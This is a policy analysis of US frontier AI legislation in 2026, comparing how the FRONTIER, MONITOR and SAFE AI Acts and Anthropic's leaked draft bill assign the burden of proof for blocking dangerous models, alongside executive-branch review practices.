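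Senator Sanders has since gone beyond the statement. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the bill Sanders presented on 23 September would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. The objection about proof no longer matters under a permanent ban, because a company with perfect evidence of safety would still have to persuade Congress to change the law. The plan that the Office of Sen. Sanders published would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. A slow regulator could therefore prolong the pause even if every developer had its evidence ready.

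### Federal review before release in December 2026

No federal law requires approval before release, but the Trump administration already reviews frontier models, so the written law no longer fully describes what companies are free to do.

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of these models, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026), citing the news site FedScoop. By July the White House had clamped down on advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu. In October the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was appointed to lead it.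 The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Hashim and colleagues describe the result as something close to licensing, and think a bill requiring approval before release would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), an AFP report from mid-October, describes the same policy as relying mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders. Both descriptions can be right if companies would lose too much by refusing. A president can't create a general licence for AI by executive order alone, but he can stop federal agencies from buying a company's products, as Trump did with Anthropic in February, so a developer whose review went badly might well delay release.

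As of December 2026, review before release is legally voluntary but seems close to compulsory in practice for the most advanced models. It is mainly officials who decide what a developer has to show. The next president could end the arrangement in a day, as Trump ended Biden's order on safe AI.

People who argue about the new bills can therefore compare them with two versions of the status quo, the written law and what officials now do. Compared with the written law, compulsory approval would be a sharp break with the tradition that software needs no permission. It would change current practice much less, and might even help developers by giving them a fixed procedure. A bill that lets the government block a model only after proving that it is dangerous looks like a new restriction if the baseline is the written law, but may be a relaxation of current practice.

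### Four proposals compared

The three main frontier AI bills in Congress are weeks old in their present form. Trahan published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The table also includes the draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October.

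| Proposal | Who must act first | Who must show what, and to what standard | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | The government, if it wants to block a model | Developers face independent checks but no binding federal safety standard; in the July version, the commerce secretary had to justify an emergency order | The developer can release the model |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | The developer, by seeking approval | The developer has to win approval, with independent organisations checking the model | The model stays unreleased |
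| SAFE AI Act, draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government evaluators, who test the model before anyone uses it, even inside the company | The model has to meet safety standards set by the government, and the secretary can block it if the danger seems unacceptable | At first, the developer can release the model; once the testing rules apply, an untested model would presumably have to wait |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department, by going to court | The department has to convince a federal court that the model poses a catastrophic risk, and the court owes its view no deference | The developer can release the model |

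If the evidence about a new model is too weak to convince anyone either way, the MONITOR Act would prohibit its use, while the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would allow it.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows that whether a model is suspended before or after the government makes its case can matter as much as who bears the burden of proof. According to Policy Gradients, the commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could then request a quick hearing, at which the secretary had to justify the order, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day. Both this version and Anthropic's draft require the government to make the case, but the July version keeps the model off the market during the dispute, while Anthropic's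 draft leaves it on the market unless the court orders otherwise.

If the argument takes 90 days, then for those 90 days a mistaken suspension deprives users of a good model, while a mistaken delay in suspending exposes the public to a dangerous one.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act divide the burden of proof between developers and the government. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide use. Jacobs describes a separate emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". So developers would ordinarily have to supply the evidence, but the government would have to find an urgent danger before using the emergency power.

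The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three congressional bills that directly addresses the pace of AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, could require a company to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within set limits. Hashim and colleagues think it could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on growth would also address the problem of many small releases. If a company could gain at most ten points a year on some index, it could release three upgrades of 3.3 points each, but the fourth would have to wait. Officials would have to choose the index and justify the limit.

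Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power would take effect almost immediately. If AI capability doubled every year, as in the earlier hypothetical example, it would almost triple in those 18 months.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October. A company spokesperson said the draft would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish the results, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. All of this goes further than current federal law.

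*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that, under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model. The department would have to make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous, even if an independent evaluator had already said so. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, noticed that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model unblocked.

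Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, and blocking it would cost $5 billion. The expected loss from leaving it on the market is $50 billion, so a court that weighed both harms would block it. Under Anthropic's draft, the court would consider the danger only when the department tried to show that the model posed a catastrophic risk, and a judge might not think 0.5% was enough. Even if the department succeeded, every harm the court must consider under the draft would still count against blocking.

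The effect may be smaller than Calvin fears. Judges usually weigh the harm on both sides before granting an injunction, and the draft does not appear to forbid this. But if the law names only one kind of harm, the developer's lawyers will argue that Congress did so on purpose.

Anthropic has a good reason to want a court involved, since Judge Lin found that one of the supply-chain designations against it was unlawful retaliation. A commerce secretary who could unilaterally block any model could retaliate in the same way against a company that had refused a military contract. An independent court protects against this, and it could still do so if the law told it to weigh both harms. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic is more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone.

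The draft would also make the rules hard to tighten later. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder to get under the draft than under existing law. If he is right, a bill that Anthropic presented as new regulation would strengthen the presumption in favour of release in this respect.

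Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other problems. The instructions to the court would be among the easiest to correct, since one more clause could require the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use.
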